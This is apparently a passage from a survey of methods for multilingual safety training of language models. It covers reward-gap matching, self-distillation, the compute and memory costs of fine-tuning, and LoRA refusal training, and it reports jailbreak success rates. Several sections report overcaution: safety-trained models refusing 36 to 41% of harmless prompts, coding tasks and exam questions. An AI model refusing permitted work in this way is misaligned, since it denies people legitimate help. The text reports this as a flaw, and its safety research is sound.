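Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do this by comparing how strongly a model prefers safe answers in different languages. For a request $x$ in language $k$, with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, they calculate the reward gap:

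$$g_k = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, so a token of the safe answer was on average about 4.9 times as likely as a token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as likely in Swahili. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% of the time in Swahili.

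Training then pulls the gap in the other language towards the English one:

$$\mathcal{L} = (\beta\, g_k - g_{\text{en}})^2$$

The English gap $g_{\text{en}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the other gap. A second term keeps the model's hidden states for English requests close to their original values. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, while this loss is zero when the scaled gap equals the English gap.

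Zhao and colleagues used reward-gap matching to train Llama-3.1-8B on 100 requests. Average attack success on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% after DPO on the same data. In Swahili it fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO left it at 37.1%. Between 100 and 400 examples per language, the results for reward-gap matching stayed about the same, and some rival methods got worse. The researchers conclude that improving the training signal helps more than adding data, though 400 examples is still very few.

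Reward-gap matching needs preferred and rejected answers in every language because its formula can't work without them, although Lemofouet and colleagues write that it doesn't require them. Zhao and colleagues used Google Translate to translate each request and both its answers into six languages, producing 700 pairs, including the English ones. The method tolerates poor translations better than DPO does.

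Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a multilingual consistency loss to ordinary safety training in one language, and need no answers in the other languages. The loss makes the hidden states for translations of the same request point in more similar directions. If a Swahili request produces a hidden state that points in the same direction as the one for its English version, a refusal learned in English should also apply in Swahili. The method addresses the missing connection that Oppong and colleagues found.

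The training still needs each request in every language, plus the usual safety data, including answers, in one of them. Bu and colleagues' results suggest better transfer across languages. But in a test on vision-language models, Shi and colleagues report a lower attack success rate for their own method, which trains shared safety neurons using only English data (about 6% on Gemma, compared with 10.6% for Bu and colleagues' method).

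### Learning from requests alone

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that needs no written answers in any language. As in SafeSteer, the teacher and the student are the same model, but here the teacher gets extra information instead of a steered hidden state. For example, the student receives only a request in Bengali, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Training pulls the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as if it had the English version too.

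Some tokens count more than others. The weight of the token at position $t$ is

$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\big(1 - p_s(y_t^{*})\big)$$

Here $H_t$ measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability over its 32 most likely tokens, and $p_s(y_t^{*})$ is the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. The weight is high where the teacher gives a token a much higher probability than its alternatives and the student gives that token a low probability. For example, if the first bracket is 0.9 and the student gives the token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. The researchers then rescale the weights within each answer. Weighting lowered Llama-3-8B's attack success from 3.3% to 2.0%, so most of the improvement comes from the teacher's extra information.

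Qin and colleagues trained on requests from XSafety in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. XSafety has no answers, so they paid for GPT-4o to write answers for training the rival methods, at an estimated cost of $650 for safe answers alone and $1,200 for pairs. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Training | Answers needed | Attack success, ten languages | Attack success, Swahili | MMMLU |
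|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2 | 69.5 | 48.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Safe | 8.5 | 50.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO | Safe and unsafe | 8.4 | 53.3 | 41.5 |
| Reward-gap matching | Safe and unsafe | 11.8 | 14.9 | 47.9 |
| Self-distillation | None | 2.0 | 4.1 | 48.2 |

The protection carried over to Swahili, which was not among the training languages. Surprisingly, self-distillation worked less well when the researchers gave the teacher a finished refusal instead of the English request and the reasoning instruction. Attack success was 11.6%, and the MMMLU score fell to 18.6.

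Self-distillation still needs accurate translations of the requests, and XSafety's translations went through two rounds of professional proofreading. It requires less data work but more computing. One pass through the data took 2.1 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 1.35 hours for DPO, because the student model has to generate its own answers. When each method was limited to 30 minutes, however, self-distillation still had a much lower attack success rate, at 2.7% compared with 11.1% for DPO.

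In Qwen3-8B, Swahili attack success fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%. The researchers count unusable answers as safety failures, and these made up 61.0 of the remaining 67.6 points. In one example, the trained model recognized the harm while reasoning in English but then wrote garbled Swahili. More safety data wouldn't fix that, since the model first has to learn better Swahili.

### Why so few examples can be enough

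SafeSteer can work with 100 requests because it strengthens refusals that the model has already learned. Steering towards refusal requires an existing refusal direction, so the method assumes that the model can already refuse, which is true of modern assistants but not of models fresh from pretraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Zhao and colleagues tested a weak starting behavior by training Llama-3.1 to match the Bengali reward gap instead of the English one. Attack success rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. Self-distillation also depends on the starting behavior. Qin and colleagues warn that if a model doesn't refuse well in English, the student may copy or even amplify its failures.

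The small numbers therefore leave out the data that first taught the model to refuse. Nobody has shown that Olmo 3 needed all of its 110,295 supervised safety prompts, but comparing them with SafeSteer's 100 requests is misleading because SafeSteer starts with a model that has already had safety training.

The RefusEU experiment has the same problem, because the models that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained had also learned to refuse before the group disabled their refusals. Bianchi and colleagues provide better evidence that a few hundred examples can create refusals, since Meta had released the original Llama models without safety training. The newer methods haven't been shown to create refusals in models without earlier safety training.

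This condition need not rule out low-resource languages, because most released assistants already refuse harmful requests in English. A method that extends those refusals to Yoruba could greatly reduce the number of safety examples people have to write in Yoruba, though its success would still depend on how well the model understands and writes the language.

### What a small set can miss

A hundred examples can't cover every kind of harm. If 1% of a large collection concerns a particular harm, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. This matters less if training on one kind of harm protects against others, as it often seems to. SafeSteer reduced attack success on SORRY-Bench from 19.3% to 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 17.3% to 17.1% for Llama-3-8B. The 100 requests therefore left most of Llama-3-8B's weaknesses on the test in place. These averages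 don't show which kinds of harm the training missed.

Over-refusal is another concern, because many of these methods train only on harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested their trained models on 805 harmless instructions and found no over-refusal. However, these were ordinary requests, such as a question about Larry Page or a speech about innovation. A model can answer those and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, as Llama often did after the supervised training by Neuwinger and colleagues. The main results for reward-gap matching and self-distillation don't include refusal rates for harmless requests. Their general exams would reveal a model that refuses everything, but probably not one that has become too cautious about medicine or chemistry.

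Transfer from English also can't supply knowledge about local harms. Zhao and colleagues defend such transfer by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. That argument works for what Aakanksha and colleagues call global harms, such as hiring a hitman. It works less well when a user asks for a product recommendation and the model doesn't know that a product sold in Hausa-speaking areas is toxic. The request itself is harmless, so even perfect refusals in English don't help unless the model also learns that the product is toxic.

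Other local harms may be easier to cover. Oppong and colleagues found that, within one language, literal and localized versions of a request produced similar hidden states, though both had little connection to English. A method that connects translated requests to English refusals might therefore also work for many localized ones, but nobody has tested this with the methods described here. Local data can help in any case. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a Singaporean content filter built with local harm categories and mixed-language Singlish text outperformed commercial filters across 17 tests.

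Finally, researchers have tested these methods only on small models. The largest had 8 billion weights for SafeSteer and 9 billion for reward-gap matching, and the multilingual STAR-1 test used a model with 1.5 billion. Larger models may learn more from each example, or they may need wider coverage. The second possibility is worth considering because English data alone was enough for the smaller of the two models Krasnodębska and colleagues trained, but not for the larger.

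## What full fine-tuning costs

Training on 100 requests instead of a million makes a run much shorter but hardly changes how much memory full fine-tuning needs. Papers that call full fine-tuning expensive often don't distinguish between the memory needed to hold a model while it trains, the computation, the experiments needed to find a workable mixture of safety and general data, and the abilities the model loses. Freezing most of the weights reduces some of these far more than others.

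### Memory

Most developers train with an optimizer called Adam. The simple training step shown earlier moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient ($a$) and one of the squared gradient ($v$), and takes the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size. This makes training work better, but the graphics processors (GPUs) have to store both averages for every weight.

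Developers usually train in mixed precision. The model computes with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights because rounding would otherwise erase very small updates. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the usual breakdown, applied here to a model with 8 billion weights:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Total for 8 billion weights |
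|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 16 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 16 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

An H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 GB. The table also leaves out the activations, which the training program must keep until it has computed the gradients. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory use peaked at 175 GiB (188 GB) when fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

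Frozen weights need no gradients, averages or 32-bit copies, so the same model takes 16 GB. An adapter with 40 million trainable weights, 0.5% of the model's size, adds 0.64 GB at 16 bytes per weight. The total is less than 17 GB, which leaves plenty of room for activations on one H100.

For an open model with a trillion weights, full fine-tuning needs 16 TB of memory before activations, or 200 H100s. Freezing the model and training an adapter of the same proportion reduces this to 2.08 TB, or 26 H100s. A group with a single eight-GPU server still can't train such a model in 16-bit precision without moving some of the data off the GPUs. Some large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the GPUs still have to store the unused experts.

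Full fine-tuning doesn't always need 16 bytes per weight. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues store the averages in 8 bits and the weights in 24, reducing the total to 7 bytes. Peak memory for the Llama run fell to 113 GiB (121 GB), and the model's GSM8K score was 75.0% instead of 75.1%. The same compression saves little memory in adapter training, because frozen weights take up nearly all of it. Comparing adapter training with full fine-tuning under standard Adam can therefore exaggerate the adapter's advantage.

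### Computation

A common rule estimates the computation for training as six operations per weight per token. With 4,000 safety examples of 500 tokens each, or 2 million tokens, the 8-billion-weight model needs

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{6}) \approx 10^{17}\ \text{operations}$$

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) uses the same rule and assumes that a GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 per hour. On those figures, one pass through the 2 million tokens of safety data takes four minutes and costs about 13 cents. The speed is realistic, since Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, and at that rate the pass would take a little over four minutes.

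But a single H100 can't hold the 128 GB that these four minutes of work require. The mismatch between memory and computation is even greater for a trillion-weight model. One pass through the same examples takes about eight GPU-hours if the model uses all its weights for every token. The 200 H100s needed to store everything would finish that pass in about two and a half minutes.

A real run was similarly short. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. This took ten minutes on eight H200 GPUs, which would cost less than $3 at $2 per GPU-hour, but it used 414 GB of memory. The standard estimate is 512 GB even without activations, so the run probably stored some numbers in fewer bytes than that estimate assumes.

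Even a single pass through all 1.84 million MSafeTemp prompts would take only about 31 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-weight model, assuming 500 tokens per prompt and answer. Liang and colleagues' description of multilingual safety training as "computationally expensive" doesn't fit a single small run. For small safety sets, the larger obstacles are memory and the need to repeat the run many times.

The language of the examples also affects how much computation is needed, because models split some languages into more tokens than others. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model adapted to eight Indian languages. The model's original vocabulary averaged 3.55 tokens per word in these languages. Adding 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary reduced this to 2.18, so the same training text took 39% fewer tokens.

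### What freezing weights saves

Of the six operations per weight and token, two carry the data forward through the network, two carry gradients back to earlier layers, and two calculate how each weight should change. Freezing a weight removes only the last two. If the trained weights are spread across all the layers, freezing the rest saves at most about a third of the computation, even if the trained weights make up only 0.03% of the model, as in the work by Shi and colleagues.

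The amount of computation depends more on where the trained weights are than on how many there are, because gradients only have to travel back to the earliest layer that contains a trained weight. If all the trained weights are in the last quarter of the layers, training takes about 2.5 operations per weight instead of 6, or 58% fewer.

A poor implementation can lose even these savings. The simplest way to make a sparse update is to calculate the whole gradient and apply the mask of ones and zeros, $m$. A standard (dense) optimizer still stores both averages and the 32-bit copy for every weight, even though most weights never change. The 8-billion-weight model still takes 128 GB, and the computation is about the same as in full fine-tuning. To save memory, the program has to store gradients and averages only for the chosen weights. For 0.03% of 8 billion weights, these take less than 0.1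 GB on top of the 16 GB for the model.

Conversely, a method can save memory and still change every weight. *BAdam* (2024) describes an optimizer that trains one block of weights at a time and keeps gradients and averages only for that block. For a model with $M$ billion weights in $D$ equal blocks, it needs

$$2M + \frac{16M}{D}\ \text{GB}$$

For a model with 8 billion weights in 32 blocks, this comes to 20 GB. Memory use depends on how many weights the optimizer handles at once, so the share of weights a method changes is a poor guide to how much memory it needs.

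A mask can also fail to freeze the weights. Many developers use AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if the gradient is zero, by subtracting $\eta\lambda\theta$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. Raj and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train only the new vocabulary entries. Over 8,000 steps, the supposedly frozen entries drifted by about 4%, and the model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, dropped from 71.5% to 34.0%. They then restored the frozen entries after every step, but this didn't fully protect the model's English. Training on Indian languages alone still gave only 50.0%. With 10% English text in the mixture, the score reached 79.0%, the same as before they changed the vocabulary.

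Freezing weights saves even less in reinforcement learning, where most of the computation goes into generating answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to build Olmo 3. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning version, generating answers took 87% of the energy used in DPO and reinforcement learning. The answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for them. An adapter would reduce the energy used for updates but leave most of the total unchanged.

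### The search for a workable mixture

Developers rarely find the right settings on the first attempt. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, for example, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with five amounts of general data, from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. They also compared three sources of general data. Adding more of the general data tended to protect the model's abilities but weakened the safety gains.

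Suppose a developer tries all fifteen combinations at four learning rates (step sizes), for a total of 60 runs. At 500 tokens per example, training an 8-billion-weight model for one pass in every run takes 16 GPU-hours in total. The developer then has to test the 60 resulting models. The HarmBench part of MSafeTemp contains 216,486 prompts, so if a model generates 300 tokens for each, one full test produces 65 million tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so one test needs about eleven times as much computation as the four-minute training run. Testing all 60 models would take 43 GPU-hours if GPUs generated text as efficiently as they train, but they are usually less efficient.

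Training and testing would cost about $120 for the 8-billion-weight model and $15,000 for a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token. The developer could save money by testing most candidates on a small sample. Freezing weights doesn't make a test cheaper, but it can reduce the number of runs if it protects general ability without a carefully balanced mixture.

Real projects repeat much more work than this. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. Evaluation, merging and checking took about 12 more hours. Morrison and colleagues calculate that experiments and failed runs used 82.2% of the GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 project and more than 91% in every post-training stage. In DPO the share was 97.1%,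 or about 33 GPU-hours of experiments and failed runs for each GPU-hour in a final run. These figures cover all of post-training, so a project that only adds refusals might need fewer experiments.

### The safety tax

Full fine-tuning can also weaken some of a model's abilities. Huang and colleagues tested this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers made by training a Qwen assistant on worked solutions. They fully fine-tuned it on one of two safety datasets, each with 1,000 examples. Every DirectRefusal example has the same reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning that leads to a safe answer.

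The reasoning benchmarks were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). For the safety test, each model received 1,000 harmful requests, and a moderation model labeled the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
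| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the original assistant. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered reasoning scores by only 7 points on average.

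Two other reasoning models built on the same assistant also lost ability after SafeChain training, but only one became safer. LIMO-32B scored 8 points lower on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this model lost little because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so they resembled what it would have written itself. This fits the earlier finding for the small Chinese-English model, which forgot less when it trained on its own refusals.

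The experiment doesn't show that safety training must harm reasoning. DirectRefusal repeats the same short thought 1,000 times and includes no harmless requests, so the model may have learned to stop thinking or to refuse exam questions. Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, but Mou and colleagues often found it in models they had fully fine-tuned on safety data alone. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, and they note that reinforcement learning might give different results.

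A lower exam score can also reflect a change in how the model presents its answers. Raj and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 51.0% to 85.8%. About 94% of the gain came from the model more often putting its final answer in the box that the scoring program checked. Safety training could lower a score by making the model use the box less often, without making it worse at mathematics, though users would still notice if it stopped giving clear answers.

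The loss seems to be common under full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, also found it with DirectRefusal in three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They suspect that full fine-tuning makes many changes that aren't needed for refusal. Researchers are trying to avoid the loss while keeping full fine-tuning. For instance, *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that first teaches a model to reason about safety and then uses reinforcement learning on examples of moderate difficulty.

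### Post-training as a share of training cost

Developers seldom publish the cost of safety training alone, but some report the cost of post-training as a whole. The shares below count only the training runs that led to the released models.

| Model | Post-training GPU-hours | Share of reported training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 7,128 | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 96,561 | 7.9% |
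| Gnani Evon | 17,968 | 34% |

The first figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which reports 2.788 million GPU-hours for the whole training. The Olmo shares are somewhat too low, because Morrison and colleagues count a supervised stage on reasoning data as part of the base shared by the Think and Instruct versions. The Think version then needed far more post-training than the Instruct version, mainly because it generated long answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 0.2% is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to post-train a reasoning model today.

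Evon, the model for Indian languages by Raj and colleagues, has the highest share because its developer, Gnani.AI, started from NVIDIA's base model and didn't pay for the original pretraining. For a group that downloads a finished assistant and only adds safety training, safety is the entire training cost. A low share at a large laboratory is therefore weak evidence that such a group can afford the work.

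### Who bears the cost

A small safety run costs a frontier laboratory almost nothing compared with its other computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about 10% of it on the final training of released models. A company of that size already has the 200 GPUs needed for a trillion-weight model. It probably worries less about the computing cost than about the model losing several points in mathematics, or the staff time needed to test every change.

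Academic groups can rent the GPUs for full fine-tuning much more easily than they can buy them. Three H100s have enough memory for the 8-billion-weight Llama run and rent for about $6 an hour, at $2 per GPU. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) gives prices of about $130,000 for a machine with four H100s and $250,000 for one with eight. A group that has to use its own hardware might have an RTX 3090, a $1,300 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. One such card can hold the frozen 8-billion-weight model and a small adapter if the examples are short, but full fine-tuning with standard Adam would need at least six cards before counting activations.

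Smaller developers may be able to afford the final training run but not the development work before it. Evon's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would cost about $36,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, not counting tests, failed runs and discarded versions. If these took 91% of the total computing, as in Olmo 3's post-training, the full cost would be about $400,000.

Full fine-tuning also takes more storage when each language has its own version. Forty-four fully fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-weight model take up 704 GB, while one frozen model with 44 adapters of 40 million weights each takes up less than 20 GB. With adapters, a server can offer all the languages while keeping only one copy of the large model in memory. When the developer updates the original model, the maintainer has to retrain and retest all 44 versions with either method. A single multilingual model, like those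 Neuwinger and colleagues trained, avoids the extra copies, but a fix for Yoruba may change how the model behaves in Polish, so the maintainer has to test both.

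## Safety training with low-rank adapters

Freezing a model and training a small low-rank adapter (LoRA) saves memory and storage. Several studies from 2025 report that it also avoids most of the safety tax. That could matter more to a large developer than the memory savings, since the developer would no longer have to search for a workable mixture of safety and general data. But the studies' results differ on which models benefit, and they may not have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at its best.

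### How a low-rank adapter works

Full fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where the change $\Delta W$ can be any matrix of the same size. For a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, a size that occurs in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B, training has to set 58,720,256 numbers. LoRA freezes $W$ and builds the change from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ is 4,096 by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by 14,336. Their product has the same dimensions as $W$, but training adjusts only $r \times (4{,}096 + 14{,}336)$ numbers. At rank $r = 1$, that is 18,432 numbers, or 0.03% of the number in $W$. At rank 16, it is 294,912, or 0.5%. The developer chooses the rank and the constant $\alpha$.

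In return, the change can take only a simple form. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. For an input $x$, written as a column, the layer's output becomes

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

A rank-1 adapter calculates one number, $a \cdot x$, which measures how far the input $x$ points in the direction $a$, and adds $b$ multiplied by this number to the output. If $a \cdot x$ is large for harmful requests and $b$ moves the hidden state towards refusal, a rank-1 adapter could be enough to teach refusal. Each additional rank adds another pair of directions.

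Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum of the $r$ pairs into an average, which keeps the early updates about the same size at every rank. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, this is partly why the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank. After training, the developer can add the product to $W$ or keep the adapter as a separate file.

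### Why refusal might need only a few directions

In the SafeSteer experiment, adding a single direction to the hidden state at one layer made models refuse almost everything. A weight change along one direction might therefore work too. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports this with experiments on steering vectors meant for other behaviors, which can weaken refusal as a side effect. Removing the harmful part of such a vector as a single direction generally gave a better result than removing four or eight directions.

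Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured how many directions a model's weights change along during full fine-tuning. Their measure, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions in a change by the square of the strongest, so a change spread evenly over 50 directions scores 50. When they fully fine-tuned a reasoning model with 14 billion weights to refuse, the changes in most layers scored about 40 to 100. They conjecture that the unnecessary directions damage reasoning. The measurement doesn't prove this, because most of those directions could be harmless.

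*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that a model has a stable set of directions reserved for safety, which developers can edit without affecting anything else. Finding directions that control refusal in one model, on one set of prompts, does not establish that such a set exists. LoRA depends on a weaker assumption, that some low-rank change produces refusals. Experiments have to show whether that change also affects other abilities.

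### Refusal training on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They used the DirectRefusal data, which repeats the same thought in every example. They trained rank-1 adapters in the feed-forward layers for ten passes through the data and full models for five, and tested the models after each pass. A guard model judged the answers to 310 harmful requests.

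LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to their original levels. Some scores fell slightly, for example in coding for the largest model, and the smallest model sometimes improved.

The researchers then looked for the smallest adapter that would work in the 14-billion-weight model. Rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Each feed-forward layer in this model has three matrices. Adapting only the up-projection, which expands the hidden state, worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on the coding tests. Adapting only the down-projection, which shrinks the state, was clearly worse. Adapting sixteen middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as adapting all of them, but adapting sixteen early or late layers did not. If each up-projection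 had the size of the example matrix above, sixteen rank-1 adapters would contain fewer than 300,000 weights.

Fully fine-tuned models may retain some of the reasoning ability they appear to have lost. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that these models often refuse coding tasks unless the test supplies the opening words of an answer. They removed the opening words because supplying them also stops reasoning models from thinking first. Refusing harmless coding tasks makes a model useless to a programmer, even if it can still write the code.

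They didn't directly measure over-refusal for LoRA or full fine-tuning, though it can be severe in these models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on a set of harmless prompts. The safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4% of the prompts, while the original model refused 1.6%.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also develop a theory using a much simpler linear model with one old task and one new one. Nothing in the new data preserves the old skill, so full fine-tuning erases it completely if training runs for long enough. LoRA can change only a few directions. It uses as many as the new task needs, and any spare ones erase the strongest directions of the old skill. The damage is small if the old skill is high-dimensional, meaning it depends on many directions of similar strength. In their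 simulations, the old skill had an effective dimension of 1.2, 15.5 or 118.5. Under the theory's upper bound, one spare direction could destroy up to 83% of the skill at the lowest dimension but less than 1% at the highest.

The theory assumes that the two tasks use separate directions and that training continues until nothing more changes. Real safety training stops after a few passes over the data, so the theory overestimates how much full fine-tuning forgets. The researchers also didn't measure the dimension of any real skill. They argue that reasoning is probably high-dimensional because it is complex, while following instructions is simpler. LoRA should then protect an ordinary instruction-tuned assistant less well. When they trained such an assistant, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, LoRA indeed no longer gave a good compromise between safety and ability.

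### Refusal training on instruction-tuned models

Mou and colleagues found the opposite in larger instruction-tuned models. They wanted to avoid the difficult choice of which general data to mix in. In their experiments with full fine-tuning, the general data set LIMA gave the largest safety gains and the largest losses of ability, and OpenOrca gave the smallest of both. But LIMA contributed only 1,030 examples and OpenOrca 10,000, so the difference may reflect the amount of general data more than its content. That would fit the trade-off they found when they varied the amount of OpenOrca data.

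They then trained three assistants on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the answers. One version of full fine-tuning also used 12,000 OpenOrca examples, but LoRA used only the safety data. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning. The attack success rates are for WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
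|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
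| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

LoRA's result was most striking on Llama, where it made the model almost as safe as full fine-tuning on the same data but lowered its MMLU score by one point instead of 45. In all three models, attacks also succeeded less often after LoRA than after the mixed runs, even though LoRA used no general data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a similar result but needed a higher rank (16).

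The drop in MMLU score to 9.34 can't be due to lost knowledge alone, because guessing among four options would score about 25. Mou and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it begins with the right letter, so a refusal scores zero, and they saw the fully fine-tuned models refuse many harmless requests. The format of the answer also matters. Mixed training raised Llama's score by nine points, and 12,000 general examples are unlikely to have taught it that much. The mathematics and conversation scores also fell after full fine-tuning, so the harm is real, but much of it may be over-refusal and changes in how the models answer.

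LoRA was less effective with DPO, leaving attack success at 11.15% for Llama, 29.40% for Qwen and 40.00% for Mistral, far above the rates after supervised fine-tuning. Full DPO on safety data alone lowered it to 6.45%, 15.95% and 0.05%, but Llama's MMLU score fell to 11.83 and Mistral's to 0.16. DPO changed the weights less than supervised fine-tuning did, which would explain both its smaller safety gains and its generally milder side effects with LoRA.

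Developers often find new jailbreaks after release, so Mou and colleagues also tested repeated patching. They split the 15 jailbreak types in their data into three groups and trained on each group in turn. With LoRA, attack success against Llama fell to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, and its MMLU score ended at 53.70. Full fine-tuning lowered attack success only to 8.65%, with an MMLU score of 44.65. But the full fine-tuning runs used DPO while the LoRA runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the differences can't be attributed to LoRA alone. The test does show that three rounds of LoRA training need not reduce a model's general ability. However, the attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas a real attacker would adapt to each patch.

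### Do the updates stay out of the way?

Mou and colleagues explain their results geometrically. Every matrix amplifies some input directions strongly and barely responds to others. If a safety update responds only to directions that barely affect the original matrix's output, it should leave the output for ordinary inputs almost unchanged. In the ideal case, the update's directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to the ones the model already uses.

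To test this, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the original matrices with those of the updates. An overlap of 0 means two directions are orthogonal, and 1 means they are identical. Even the largest overlaps were typically below 0.1 for LoRA, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA updates for finance and code overlapped more with the original matrices than the safety update did, and they harmed general ability more.

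The low overlap, with values below 0.1, is not far from what chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.016, and the researchers report the largest of many comparisons. Full fine-tuning's high overlap is more unusual. Eight directions are also a small part of a matrix, and the model may use many of the others for mathematics or code.

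The measurements of hidden states are better evidence. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it changed the hidden states less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks. A good safety update should have this effect, regardless of the geometry that produces it.

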